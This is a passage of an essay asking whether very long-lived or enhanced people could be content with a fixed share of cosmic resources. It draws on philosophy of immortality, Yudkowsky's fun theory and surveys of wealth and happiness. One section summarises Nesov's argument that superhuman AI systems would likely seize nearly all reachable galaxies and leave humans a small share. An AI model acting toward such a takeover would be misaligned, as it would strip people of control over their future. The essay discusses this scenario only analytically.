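Scheffler's separate argument would apply even to someone who never got bored. He thinks that people value things as they do because their time is limited, and concludes that "an eternal life would, in a sense, be no life at all." A second essay from IEET sorts his reasons into three. People measure success by stages of life, so learning to read is an achievement for a child but not for an adult. Ideas such as illness, danger and safety get much of their meaning from the fact that we can die. Choices matter because choosing one thing means giving up another, which would stop being true if there were always time to do both. In *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, Scheffler accepts that it is reasonable to fear death, but holds that people must die if they are to stay confident that what they do has value. He adds that this confidence depends far more on other people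 surviving us than on our own survival.

The IEET essay points out that Scheffler is discussing people who cannot die under any circumstances, even if they want to. Advocates of longer life usually hope only for a body that does not age but can still be killed in an accident. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin call this medical immortality. They cite an estimate by the longevity researcher Steven Austad that a person immune to ageing and disease would live 5,775 years on average before a fatal accident. If the risk were the same every year, half of today's 8.3 billion people would be dead after about 4,000 years, and only around 250 would reach the age of 100,000. People with medical immortality would therefore still have plenty of reason not to put things off.

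They would also not live for eons. To live a million years on average, a person would need to cut the yearly risk of death by a factor of about 170, and the obvious way to do that is to keep copies of one's mind in several places. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin find it exceedingly hard to imagine how anyone could survive a direct hit from a bomb, but it is fairly easy to imagine for a mind that runs on replaceable hardware. Their reassurance therefore applies better to biological people than to those who might use up a fixed share of resources.

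Ferrero (2015) argues in *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality* that deliberation needs scarce opportunities, and that opportunities can be scarce even in a life that never ends. This reply still works for someone with backup copies. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin give examples. Anyone who wants to see the pyramids has to go before they crumble, and a father who wants to see his child's first steps has to be there that year. Voyages to distant galaxies are a larger example, since an immortal who puts off leaving for too long can never arrive.

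A fixed share would create scarcity. An owner who uses a star for one project cannot use it for another, however long he lives. So if Scheffler is right that valuing anything requires giving something up, a limited share would preserve some of the conditions for valuing things, and an unlimited claim on resources would remove them. This argument has limited force, though, because a person with modest habits and 10^33 years of supplies is unlikely to feel constrained.

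Scheffler's argument mostly leaves open how many resources a very long life would use. If people who lost the sense of limited time stopped valuing their projects, they would want less, and a fixed share would be ample, though they would still use power while they put things off. If scarce opportunities are enough to keep them valuing things, they would go on wanting, and whether the share was enough would depend on what they wanted.

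### A character that changes slowly

Williams considers only two possibilities, that a person keeps the same character or takes on a stranger's, and leaves out the gradual way people normally change. The IEET essay on Scheffler and Williams suggests that a person's life can hold together like a chain, in which each stage shares memories, beliefs and desires with the stages next to it, even if the first and last have nothing in common. The person always has desires and reasons to continue, and she never becomes a stranger to who she was the year before.

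Ferrero describes something similar from a person's own point of view. People feel bound by their recent plans and promises, but they outgrow the commitments of their youth without thinking they have died. He expects this to become a standard feature of much longer lives, in which a person would treat a limited stretch of her past and future as her concern and be merely connected to the great deal beyond it. So someone who accepts a fixed share today may care rather little about what it will buy her in a million years, though the person living then will care a lot. Whether that later person inherits the original claim is a separate problem.

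If a person's character keeps changing, we can't tell how much they will use until we know what their new desires are. A gardener who becomes a mathematician uses about as much as before, but one who takes up moving stars uses far more. Even if most of the later characters are modest, a few periods of heavy use can dominate the total. Suppose a person lives on 20 watts except for one century in every million years, when they use the whole output of the Sun for some passing ambition. One star like the Sun holds enough energy for 10^8 such centuries, so it lasts about 10^14 years. Without those centuries, which make up a hundredth of a percent of the person's life, it would last 2 × 10^35 years.

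### Minds that are no longer human

Williams and most of his critics have written about people with human minds. *Immortality and Meaning* takes the whole debate to be about endless bodily life as a human or humanoid being. The premise that one character has room for only so many kinds of experience is plausible because we know roughly how much a human being can remember, understand and enjoy. Makropulos had the same brain for three hundred years. An early objection to this appeared in Cryonics (1991), the magazine of an American organisation that freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them. The article complained that she never grew, while people who really lived so long would change psychologically and neurologically.

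Enhancement could therefore make the premise false. A person who can enlarge her memory, or acquire senses and abilities that no human has, may find new things worth wanting as the old ones run out. Yudkowsky calls the set of activities that a given mind could find new and worth doing its "fun space". Williams could still ask whether the original person had any reason to want the enlarged person's life. If the enlargement is gradual, the reply about overlapping stages can be given here too, and it seems no weaker than it is for the passage from childhood to middle age, when the mind also grows a good deal.

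Boredom limits how long a fixed share of resources has to last a person with an ordinary human mind. But if people can buy larger minds, boredom gives them a reason to do so, and to do so again each time their new interests become dull. It then increases the demand on the share.

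## The argument that growing minds always find more to want

Yudkowsky agrees with Williams that people use up whatever interests them, but he thinks a mind that keeps growing finds new interests faster than it exhausts the old ones. He first argued this in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), an essay on whether people who kept getting smarter for a million years would run out of fun, and again in *Complex Novelty* (2008). He wanted to reassure people who fear that a very long life would be dull. But people who always find more to want might always need more resources to get it, which is a problem for anyone planning to live on a fixed share.

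### How learning uses up fun and makes more of it

Yudkowsky's main example is the Rubik's Cube. Someone who has never seen one learns several deep ideas by solving it. One is that a sequence of moves can work as a tool that swaps a few pieces and leaves the others where they were. Another is that legal turns can never produce some arrangements. He came across this idea as a child, when he spent months on and off with a cube that someone had taken apart and reassembled wrongly.

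Solving a second scrambled Rubik's Cube is still fun, but it teaches less than the first. A larger cube, or a four-dimensional version on a computer, probably adds little, because mostly the same methods solve it. A smarter person would see the resemblance sooner and get bored sooner. If the set of problems never changed, more intelligent beings would therefore run out of fun faster, and chimpanzees would be better off than people, since they can spend a lifetime on tasks that would bore a human.

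Yudkowsky thinks the problems that are fun for any mind lie on the border between the trivial and the impossible. A Rubik's Cube, for example, is beyond a chimpanzee's understanding. Learning makes some problems too easy but brings others within reach, because many insights depend on earlier ones. Inventing group theory, which describes the cube's moves, is easier after solving a cube. A larger or better-designed brain brings still harder problems within reach. He judges that humans have many more ways of enjoying themselves than chimpanzees do, and he expects smarter minds to have many more than we do. He doubts that any mind could be intelligent enough to understand everything.

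### How fast fun space grows

In 2002 Yudkowsky claimed that fun space, the range of possible fun, grows exponentially as intelligence rises by equal steps. He was answering people who feared that each equal addition to fun would take an exponentially larger mind. He admitted that he lacked the mathematics to prove his claim, and his only evidence was a comparison between apes and humans. A chimpanzee's brain is roughly a third the size of ours, and one step of that size would look much the same whether fun space grew exponentially or far more slowly.

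The claim also depends on how intelligence is measured. Suppose each doubling of a mind's hardware adds one unit of intelligence, and each unit quadruples the fun space. Fun space then grows exponentially with intelligence but only as the square of the hardware, which must come out of a person's share of resources.

By 2008 his argument required much less. The number of problems that a brain of size *N* can represent grows as 2^*N*, and only a small part of them are fun. He argues that even if fun space grew as slowly as *N*², it would still contain far more than anyone could bear to explore while staying at one level. He does not say what *N* counts, and the size of the supply depends heavily on it. Suppose each unit of *N*² provides an hour of fun. If *N* is the 10^15 bits of a lifetime's memories, a human has about 10^26 years' worth. If *N* is the number of ideas a person commands, say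 100,000, the supply lasts about 1.1 million years, and someone who lives for eons would use it up.

Yudkowsky also acknowledges that he would be wrong if there were only so many insights as deep as those a cube offers. People who ran out of them would have to settle for shallower ones, and finally for facts such as the product of 845 and 109. He thinks nobody is entitled to assume this would happen, but he does not claim to have ruled it out.

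Yudkowsky's closest thing to a proof is an analogy with the Busy Beaver numbers. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a table of rules. A machine with more states has a longer table. The Busy Beaver number for *N* states is the most steps that any machine with *N* states can take on a blank tape and still stop. No single program can compute all of these numbers. He takes this to suggest an endless series of insights, none of which reduces to the ones before it, though he calls the argument inconclusive.

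When he wrote, mathematicians had proved that the first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. They believed the fifth was 47,176,870 and knew the sixth was at least 2.5 × 10^2879. In July 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge confirmed the fifth value with a computer-checked proof. In 2025 one of its contributors showed that the sixth exceeds a tower of powers of two (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos.

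These results fit both halves of Yudkowsky's argument. The collaboration had to settle the behaviour of about 181 million five-state machines, and a few general lessons were enough for all but about a dozen. Six-state machines then raised a harder problem. In 2024 contributors found one, nicknamed Antihydra, for which the question of whether it ever halts depends on a problem about whole numbers similar to the famous and still unproved Collatz conjecture. This one example does not show that harder problems will keep appearing forever.

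The 2025 result is more useful for judging how many resources a discovery needs. Yudkowsky points out that someone with unlimited time would eventually see each champion machine stop. It is physically impossible to watch the six-state champion stop, because it runs for vastly more steps than the 1.35 × 10^120 bits that Krauss and Starkman allow for all future computation. Yet a person with a computer, using almost no energy, proved that such a machine stops by reasoning about the pattern of its behaviour.

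### A map from minds to fun

*Artificial Fun* (Ziesche and Yampolskiy, 2016) tries to state the question formally. It defines a function that takes a mind and a piece of information and returns true if that mind would have fun processing that information. The mind must be able to turn the information into knowledge, and it must either be doing so for the first time (novelty fun) or enjoy the work regardless (process fun). Washing the dishes normally gives neither, while a biologist who discovers a new beetle by her usual methods has novelty fun. Euler probably had process fun when he found a new proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, about 2,000 years after Euclid first proved it.

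On this definition, a person's fun space is infinite if the function is true for infinitely many pieces of information. There are infinitely many to try, but Ziesche and Yampolskiy say they cannot prove that infinitely many would be fun, and they are almost certain that some people's fun space is finite. They are optimistic about other people mainly because technology has, in the past, given people both more free time and more to do with it. They think enhanced people would find many old challenges too simple but would gain access to much more that was new, including sensations no human has had.

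Strictly, fun space is finite for a mind of fixed size. A memory of 10^15 bits can be in at most 2^(10^15) different states, and after that the mind must repeat itself exactly. But a 20-watt mind powered by one star would run out of energy after 6 × 10^42 seconds, long before it ran out of states. Whether fun space is infinite therefore makes no difference to the owner of a fixed share. The amount of resources each new experience uses does matter, but a function that is only true or false can't represent it, so it gives the same answer for a cup of tea and for a galaxy rearranged into a sculpture.

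### What a mind must spend to keep learning

Endless novelty does not by itself require endless resources. Suppose a problem, story or piece of music fits on a page of 3,000 characters, and each character carries about one bit of information. That allows about 10^903 possible pages. A mind that ran on 20 watts and read one page every second until it had used up a star's energy would get through fewer than 10^43 of them. If only one page in 10^800 were worth reading, there would still be 10^103 good ones. Many would teach the same lesson, so we can't infer from this how many distinct lessons there are, but the mind would still have far more pages to explore than it could ever finish.

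A mind that must grow to keep learning is a different case. Yudkowsky argues that growth might be necessary because people exhaust what they can understand at their current level. He also suspects that a good life would need intelligence to rise at least fast enough to absorb what the person has learned, so that new knowledge does not become a mass of unrelated memories.

The energy needed to keep absorbing experience is fairly easy to estimate. If a person adds hardware that draws another 20 watts every century, one star's energy would last about 6 × 10^18 years, or more than 400 million times the present age of the universe. Greene's immortals, who let old memories fade, could avoid even this increase in power use.

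The resources needed to escape boredom depend on how much new fun each addition to the mind provides. Suppose the original mind has a million years of novelty, grows only when it has to, and uses power in proportion to its size. The table shows how long one star would last under four assumptions about fun space. In the middle column, the mind uses up novelty at the same pace whatever its size. In the right-hand column, the pace rises in proportion to size, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view that smarter minds learn faster.

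| How fun space grows | Constant pace (years) | Pace rises with size (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles with each added brain's worth of hardware | 2 × 10^33 | 2 × 10^33 |
| Grows as the square of the mind's size | 4 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^20 |
| Grows in proportion to the mind's size | 6 × 10^20 | 68 million |
| Adds the original amount with each doubling of the mind | 98 million | 2.4 million |

The top row uses the exponential growth that Yudkowsky claimed in 2002 would occur if hardware and intelligence rise together. The person's mind ends up only about a hundred times its original size. The second row uses the slower growth he relied on in 2008, and the star still lasts tens of billions of times the present age of the universe. The bottom row describes the fear he was trying to answer. In that row the pace rises, and the mind would have to become infinitely large within 2.4 million years.

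So the richer fun space is, the longer a fixed share lasts, because enlarging a mind slightly gives it much more novelty. If Yudkowsky is right, boredom gives people a reason to enlarge their minds, but only a little at a time. People in the bottom row would gain least from a larger share. At a constant pace, half a billion stars would add only about 29 million years to the 98 million they would get from one star, while people in the top row would live roughly 400 million times as long as on one star.

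This holds for people who grow only as much as boredom forces them to. But in Yudkowsky's ideal, people would move on before they had explored more than an infinitesimal part of the fun available at their level, a loss he compares to leaving monsters alive in a computer game. Someone who prefers a larger mind for its own sake could grow far faster than the table assumes. If they wanted a fixed percentage gain every year, as in *Continuous Improvement*, any share would soon run out. The argument about novelty neither requires nor rules out such a schedule.

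### The limit that a small share puts on growth

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, describes a future in which people hit this limit. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), he argues that if companies soon build AI systems more capable than people, those systems will probably end up with nearly all of the reachable galaxies. If the AI systems care even slightly about human welfare, they would leave humanity a small share. Life could then be as good as that share allows, since the systems would give up almost nothing by providing advanced technology.

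The minds in charge could not provide more growth without giving up matter. A given amount of matter supports only so much computing, so people with a small share could never grow to the level of the strongest minds in charge. After the stars burned out, they would also have to shrink or die sooner than those with more resources. In the discussion below the post, Nesov calls this the one unavoidable harm in such a future, because every other problem would take few resources to fix.

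Nesov is writing about AI systems that keep the rest, but the limit would be the same if people had agreed to the division themselves. By Bostrom's figure of 10^25 human minds per star, the owner of half a billion stars could run a mind about 5 × 10^33 times the size of a human one. A mind that used all the reachable stars would be 830 billion times larger than that. Someone who wants to match the largest mind cannot do so with any fixed share unless everyone else accepts a limit too. This desire for relative standing could persist in a person who had more novelty than they could ever use.

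Nesov's point is weaker for generous shares because of distance. He notes that only so much matter can gather around one star, and that a mind spread over several stars has to wait for signals to travel between them. Light takes nearly 17 minutes to cross a swarm of computers as wide as the Earth's orbit, and more than four years to travel from the Sun to the nearest other star. A mind that wants to think quickly therefore gains little from a second star, and the owner of one star could keep up with the owner of a galaxy in any conversation that took less than a few years. Extra stars would allow slower and larger thoughts, copies of oneself, or more time. But Nesov's limit would apply in full to someone whose share was a small fraction of a star.

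### Problems that people invent

Much of the novelty in these arguments comes from puzzles, but some of Yudkowsky's readers denied that puzzles are enough. One commenter on *Complex Novelty* expected people eventually to copy insights directly from one brain to another. Learning the slow way would then be a pretence, and an insight would be fun only if it were new to everybody. The commenter doubted that nature contains enough problems for everyone and thought solving one more arbitrary piece of mathematics was no better than making one more table leg. Another commenter asked what use anyone could have for the 254th Busy Beaver number.

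Yudkowsky had conceded part of this in 2002. He proposed attaching the emotions behind hunger and sex to an endless supply of harder problems, including elaborate social games. He admitted that a drive to solve cubes is arbitrary when viewed from far enough away, but added that our taste for fat is too. In the later discussion he replied that a universe has nothing outside it to affect, so people who cannot enjoy what is merely internal will have empty lives.

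Evidence from games supports his view. Interest in chess has grown since the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, according to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*. Chess players can look up the best move on a phone, and they still play. But chess is mostly a contest between people, and the result is still uncertain when two people play. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of a book by Bostrom imagines a computer that could predict from someone's genes and training exactly how much they would ever lift, and doubts that weightlifting would remain much of a sport.

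The dispute affects how large a share people would need. Invented problems take almost no resources, so people who enjoy them can live on a fixed amount each year. If only real discoveries count, people would either run out of them and stop wanting more, or turn to discoveries that take more resources than anyone has yet had. Astral Codex Ten jokes that the last open questions in science might take a particle accelerator the size of the Milky Way and an artificial brain the size of Jupiter. If each shareholder had half a billion stars, about 500 of them would have to pool everything they own to match the number of stars in the Milky Way. Most people would probably prefer invented problems such as chess. But a few researchers who care only about real problems could want more than any plausible share, especially if each wants to be the discoverer.

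### Interest and fulfilment in *Deep Utopia*

The book reviewed there is Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024), which is about what people would live for in a "solved world", where machines do everything better than humans and people can reshape their own nature. It is written as lectures by a fictional Bostrom, and much of it discusses whether interest can run out.

Bostrom accepts that a person might get all the interest there is from Shakespeare in a few decades. But he thinks the pleasure of a cup of tea renews itself, and that the 162,330th cup, on a 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one a century earlier. (The number is one more than the number of table legs carved by a character in Greg Egan's *Permutation City*, in a passage that Yudkowsky's 2008 essay was written to answer.) Drinking that many cups by age 200 means a little over two a day. Heating the water takes about two watts on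 average, so this pleasure would add about a tenth to the power needs of a 20-watt mind, and that amount would never grow.

Bostrom also discusses a person who has stopped developing altogether. He compares this person's life to a kaleidoscope, which keeps producing new patterns from fixed rules. The person's mind is fixed but has a large space to explore, and Bostrom does not think we should picture such a life as tedious.

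Bostrom concedes that his lectures will probably never interest his students as much as a toy xylophone did when they were one. In percentage terms, nobody learns that fast again. But he hopes the greater absolute sophistication of an adult mind makes up for this. If it does, a very large mind could be content to grow slowly or not at all. If people instead need percentage gains to stay interested, their needs grow exponentially and no fixed share lasts long. Most adults don't spend their lives wishing they could learn as fast as a one-year-old, which is some evidence for Bostrom's side, though adults have never had the option of doing so.

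Fulfilment also seems to need few resources on his account. In Spencer Greenberg's podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom lists things that a solved world could supply in extreme degrees, starting with pleasure and the contemplation of beauty. People could add artificial purpose by setting themselves goals with built-in restrictions, as golfers do when they agree to move the ball only with a club. A mind could do all of this with a small share of resources, unless it set itself a goal that required more. The need for restrictions helps keep that share small, because a game in which everyone may use one star is no worse than one in which everyone may use a thousand.

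Some people would find this hollow. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024), reviewing *Deep Utopia*, describes how Bostrom answers them. Thaddeus Metz, a leading writer on meaning in life, argues that a meaningful life has to produce value in the world, which is hard if machines can produce it better. Bostrom proposes that loving and appreciating what is good could be enough, and that pleasure and beauty might make up for any lost meaning. Hammerton objects that this requires a way to weigh one kind of value against another, which Bostrom does not give. Appreciation needs few resources, but a person who agrees with Metz would want to bring about something good that would not otherwise exist, and might want a great many stars to do it with. Much of that desire would be altruistic, so the claim about selfish wants does not cover it.

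Bostrom tells Greenberg that some people probably have "unlimited appetites", such as two billionaires who both want the largest yacht in the world. If one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds one of 210 metres, the first has to add 20 metres, and no amount of economic growth can satisfy both. The Economist reports Bostrom's view that some such competition is a coordination failure, which an agreement to stop competing could end. A fixed share would act a little like such an agreement because it would limit the size of any yacht, but it would not make either billionaire happy.

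A similar limit applies to people who want their lives to be interesting on a large scale. According to *New Book Summary*, a digest of the book, Bostrom thinks that how interesting a life is depends on the scale at which one looks. One person can add a good deal to a family or a town but almost nothing to the universe as a whole. Someone who wants a life that is interesting on the cosmic scale will be disappointed with half a billion stars, and very likely with a whole galaxy.

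### Honour, conquest and descendants

The economist Robin Hanson, reviewing Bostrom's book on his blog Overcoming Bias, objects that the people Bostrom imagines want what Bostrom himself wants. Hanson describes them as leftist academics in rich Western societies. Bostrom says little about honour, the pleasure of hearing those one has conquered lament, or having as many descendants as the stars in the sky and the sand on the shore, as God promises Abraham in the Bible. Many people in past societies, and some today, would find little in the book about how to fulfil their desires.

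Hanson has a point, and it applies equally to the assumption behind fixed shares. People who think selfish wants are easily met usually have comfort in mind. The desires on Hanson's list are also selfish by the test Barrett suggests, since a conqueror wants victory for his own sake, but they are harder to satisfy than a wish for comfort.

Honour uses few resources, but it requires the esteem of others, who can give only so much of it. Conquest requires someone who loses. A conqueror might accept a war game against willing opponents or computer-generated characters, and Bostrom's idea of artificial purpose would then apply. If he insists on real victims, his share cannot satisfy him, even if everyone's share doubles, because he wants more than his neighbours have, or the use of their shares. A settlement would need to protect people from him, and larger shares for everyone might give him better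 weapons.

The energy that descendants would need is easier to calculate. A founder might want descendants as numerous as the stars, as God promised Abraham. If there were one living descendant for each of the 4 × 10^20 stars in the reachable galaxies, and each used two kilowatts, the family would draw about 8 × 10^23 watts, or a fifth of one percent of the Sun's output. The fusion energy of a single star could support all of them for almost five trillion years, so a share of half a billion stars would easily be enough, provided the family stopped growing at 4 × 10^20 members.

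By contrast, a family that started with one founder and doubled every century would use up a star in about 10,300 years and half a billion stars in about 13,200. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024) criticizes Bostrom for raising this danger, that population will grow until each person is poor again, but leaving readers unsure how uncomfortable the trade-offs would be. The founder might be delighted with such an outcome, but his last descendants, with two kilowatts each and no spare stars, would have good reason to ask for a new division of resources.

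Hanson also doubts that people's desires today are much of a guide to what far more capable creatures would want. He recalls hearing that some people in the Soviet Union hoped to find aliens because they assumed such advanced beings would be communists, and he thinks many futurists make the same mistake in assuming that advanced beings would share their values. Bayesian Investor, too, expects to feel very differently about purpose after living for millions of years. Bostrom does allow for change, since people in his solved world can remake themselves, and Astral Codex Ten describes him as willing to consider beings who could appreciate art as far beyond Shakespeare as Shakespeare is beyond a tree frog. But Arena Magazine finds it odd that he never explores how anything other than humans would fare in such a world.

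If Hanson is right, the modest tastes that Bostrom describes are weak evidence that enhanced people would be content with a fixed share. Hanson's own examples, honour and conquest, are no better as forecasts, because they are human desires too. We have no evidence from enhanced people about whether a mind a billion times larger than ours would want tea, descendants, or something that would take more than its share to supply.

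## What people today want, and how it changes with wealth

Psychologists and economists have asked ordinary people how much money they want, and have compared richer people with poorer ones. Their results show whether people today would call some finite amount enough, and whether those who reach that amount then want more. The second possibility is the more likely way for a fixed share to disappoint its owner.

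### How much an ideal life costs

The psychologists Paul Bain and Renata Bongiorno asked about 8,000 people in 33 countries to imagine their "absolutely ideal life", without worrying about whether they could achieve it. Each person then chose a prize in a hypothetical lottery. The prizes started at $10,000 and increased tenfold at each step to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world (Bain 2022, *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*). The chance of winning was the same for every prize. Bain and Bongiorno used a lottery so that people would not think about the long hours, risky investments or crimes that getting the money might take.

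If everyone's wants were unlimited, everyone should have picked $100 billion. Between 8% and 39% of people did so in each country, and under 25% did overall, according to Bain's later essay *Is modern economics built on a lie?* In most countries, the majority chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia, the majority chose $1 million or less.

This suggests that many people might not outgrow a fixed share, but some of the modest answers are puzzling. Someone with a hard cap on their desires gains nothing from money above the cap, but loses nothing either, and could give the surplus away. To prefer $10 million to an equal chance of $100 billion, a person must see some drawback in being that rich, such as envy or responsibility, or must want to look modest. People give up nothing by looking modest when the prize is imaginary, so the survey may overstate how many would turn down a larger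 share of something real.

The large answers are hard to interpret too. People who chose the top prize were more likely than others to say they would use the money to help people. But when Bain and Bongiorno asked everyone to rank their values, those who chose the top prize ranked helping others no higher than anyone else did. If they meant what they said about the money, some of the apparently unlimited desires are altruistic, and the claim about selfish wants does not cover them.

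Most respondents presumably imagined an ideal life of ordinary length. Spread over fifty years, $10 million is $200,000 a year, but over a million years it is $10 a year. Invested at 2% above inflation, $10 million would yield $200,000 a year forever, but only if the economy kept growing, and a stock of hydrogen earns no interest. The answers are therefore evidence about annual need, but they don't show how much people would want for a life without end.

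What people want today is reassuring evidence about annual need. Suppose the life that $100 billion could buy uses a million times the two kilowatts an average person uses now. One Sun-like star could support it for about 2 × 10^27 years.

Gender, education and socioeconomic status made no meaningful difference to people's choices, though richer respondents should have asked for larger prizes if wants rose in step with what people have. Country mattered more, with almost 40% of Indonesians choosing the top prize but fewer than 20% of people in the UK. Bain found that this choice was more common in countries where people accept inequality and attach importance to the group. Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* mentions China as an exception, where few people had unlimited wants despite both traits.

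### A dispute over ten consumer goods

Economists who responded to the study pointed to older work by Richard Easterlin, who had concluded that wants rise as fast as income. He used a large American survey from 1975 to 1991 in which people said which of ten goods, such as a vacation home, a second car and travel, they had and which they wanted. As incomes rose, people still wanted about two more goods than they owned.

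*Are people's economic wants insatiable?* (Bain and Bongiorno, 2024) reanalysed the survey Easterlin had used. It included all 11,865 respondents, while Easterlin had used selected groups, and it used reported incomes, while some of his studies had used education as a stand-in. About a third of respondents had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer on average. Only about half said they wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average.

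Reviewers objected that a list of ten goods cannot include everything people might want. They are right, since anyone who owns all ten counts as having no unfulfilled wants, whatever else they would like. Bain replies that nobody raised this objection when Easterlin used the list, and that the questions about money in general support the same conclusion. His reply is fair, but it means the list is weak evidence for either side.

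The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. Bain quotes an economics professor who, as a journal editor, rejected the reanalysis partly because hardly any economists believe that wants are literally impossible to satisfy. Many economists would probably accept that extra goods eventually add very little. For someone who owns half a billion stars, there is almost no practical difference between extra goods adding very little and adding nothing.

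### What millionaires ask for

Most people who choose $10 million in a survey have never had it. In *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness*, Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues (2018) studied people who were closer to having it, using two surveys that a research company conducted for a large financial institution. In the second, 2,026 people in 17 countries, each with at least $1 million, rated their happiness from 1 to 10. Those who gave a rating below 10 then said how much more wealth would make them one point happier. Those who rated themselves 8 or below, and thought some increase would help, were also asked how much it would take to reach 10.

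| Increase in wealth needed | For one more point (1,760 people) | For a perfect 10 (887 people) |
|---|---|---|
| No increase would do it | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| 10% | 7.5% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 18.4% | 9.7% |
| Double | 22.3% | 23.2% |
| Five times | 9.9% | 24.5% |
| Ten times | 5.2% | 26.8% |

The right-hand column makes millionaires look greedier than they are, because it leaves out the 647 people who had already said that no increase would help. Of everyone who answered the first question, 43% said at either stage that no increase would help, and 14% said they would need ten times as much to be completely happy.

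Donnelly and colleagues point out that "no increase" is ambiguous. It could mean that a person has enough, or that no imaginable sum would help. Either way, a larger share would not make the person happier, so the ambiguity doesn't matter for deciding how large shares should be.

More worryingly, the answers did not depend on how rich people were. People with more than $10 million asked for about the same multiples as people with less than $2 million. We would expect this from a logarithmic desire, which no share can satisfy.

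But the differences in happiness between richer and poorer millionaires are smaller than their predictions imply. Among those with $1 million to $1.9 million, 49% thought that doubling their wealth or less would make them a full point happier. Compared with that whole group, people with $2 million to $4.9 million were 0.06 points happier, and people with over $10 million were 0.22 points happier. In the other survey, of 2,129 people with at least $1.5 million, satisfaction on a seven-point scale was 5.79 in the poorest group, 5.97 among those with $8 million to $14.9 million, and 5.84 in the richest group.

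These comparisons are between different people at one time, and happier people may also be better at making money. Nobody knows how typical these millionaires were, either. Still, the comparisons suggest that many people ask for more money than would do them any good. A settlement that gave people what they asked for might then use a lot of resources with little benefit, but refusing their requests would leave them feeling cheated.

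A share of the stars would be a gift, so the happiness of people with unearned wealth is also relevant. In both surveys, people were slightly less happy if a larger proportion of their sources of wealth were inheritance or marriage. In the first, satisfaction averaged 5.88 for people whose sources were all earned and 5.66 for people whose sources were all unearned. The gap is small, and it might reflect differences in character between heirs and earners.

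### Whether well-being levels off with income

The evidence on how people feel is less favourable to the fixed share than the evidence on what they ask for. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that emotional well-being rose with income and then flattened somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income*, found no plateau in more than a million reports from a large American sample of how people felt at that moment. Well-being rose linearly with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

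In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) then reanalysed Killingsworth's data and found that the plateau exists, but only among the least happy 20% of people. Perhaps the unhappiest people have troubles that money cannot remove, as Makropulos did. The relationship between income and happiness also departs from a straight line in other parts of the sample, and these departures help produce the straight line for the whole. Deaton took no part in the reanalysis, and Killingsworth and colleagues caution readers not to assume that he endorses it.

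*Subjective Well-Being and Income* (2013) had already reached a similar result by comparing rich and poor countries, and rich and poor people within the same country. It tried several definitions of "basic needs" and found no level above which higher income stopped being associated with higher well-being. It concludes, "If there is a satiation point, we are yet to reach it."

That conclusion is reasonable, but a straight line on a logarithmic scale over today's incomes does not rule out a ceiling at higher ones. Suppose the curve is *u* = *r*/(*r* + *k*), which is bounded, and *k* is $90,000 a year. Then *u* is 0.25 at $30,000, 0.5 at $90,000 and 0.75 at $270,000, so both triplings of income add the same amount, as they would if *u* were logarithmic. At about $52,000, halfway between the first two points on the logarithmic scale, the curve gives 0.366 and a straight line would give 0.375.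 No survey of moods could reliably detect such a small difference. But at $9 million a year *u* has reached 0.99, and no amount of further income could add more than 0.01.

To tell the two curves apart, researchers would need to study many very rich people. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires* quotes Killingsworth as saying that few studies include people with high incomes and almost none include anyone "genuinely rich". Donnelly and colleagues describe a 1985 study that compared 49 Americans worth more than $125 million each with average earners from the same areas. The rich were somewhat happier, but with only 49 of them it is hard to say by how much, and harder to say whether another $100 million made any difference.

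### What lottery winners get used to

A settlement would suddenly make everybody rich, and comparisons between rich and poor people cannot show what would happen to them. Lotteries come closer to an experiment. In the best-known study, from 1978, Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners, who had won about $480,000 on average, with non-winners from the same areas. According to a summary by Donnelly and colleagues, the winners were no happier than the non-winners and took less pleasure in ordinary activities such as watching television or seeing friends.

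Psychologists often explain such results by hedonic adaptation, the tendency for repeated pleasures to fade as people get used to them. If adaptation were complete, a larger share would give no lasting benefit, but people would still have a reason to keep increasing what they use, because only the increase would feel good. Someone who adapted completely and kept seeking improvement would be like Yudkowsky's person who wants each year to be 10% better than the last.

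However, 22 winners are too few to show that adaptation is complete. In a group that small, chance alone shifts the average by about a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people differ), so a small gain could go undetected. A 2007 study of 137 winners, whose prizes averaged about $200,000, found more mental stress in the year of the win and a small improvement in well-being two years later.

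Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being*, had far better data. They studied 3,362 Swedish lottery players who had won a total of $277 million, an average of about $80,000 each. They compared players only within groups where chance alone decided the size of the prize. They had also published their plan of analysis in advance, so they could not choose whichever comparison gave the most interesting result. An after-tax prize of $100,000 raised long-run life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations. They found clear evidence that wealth improves how people judge their lives as a whole, though the effect varied between measures of well-being.

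This gain is small, about a sixth of the margin of error in the 1978 study, but it lasted. People therefore don't get used to everything, and a larger share could leave its owner permanently better off. However, the Swedish prizes were ordinary sums, so the study can't show what the ten-millionth prize of $100,000 would add.

### Whether need catches up with income

Aspiration drift is the rise in what people say they need as their income rises. In the 1970s the Dutch economists Bernard van Praag and Arie Kapteyn developed a way to measure it, which van Praag (2004) compares with newer methods in *The Connexion Between Old and New Approaches to Financial Satisfaction*. They asked people what income they would call very bad, bad, insufficient, sufficient, good or very good in their own circumstances. People with more money gave higher figures, and van Praag's group at Leyden University estimated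 that this shift removes about 60% of the benefit people expect from a higher income.

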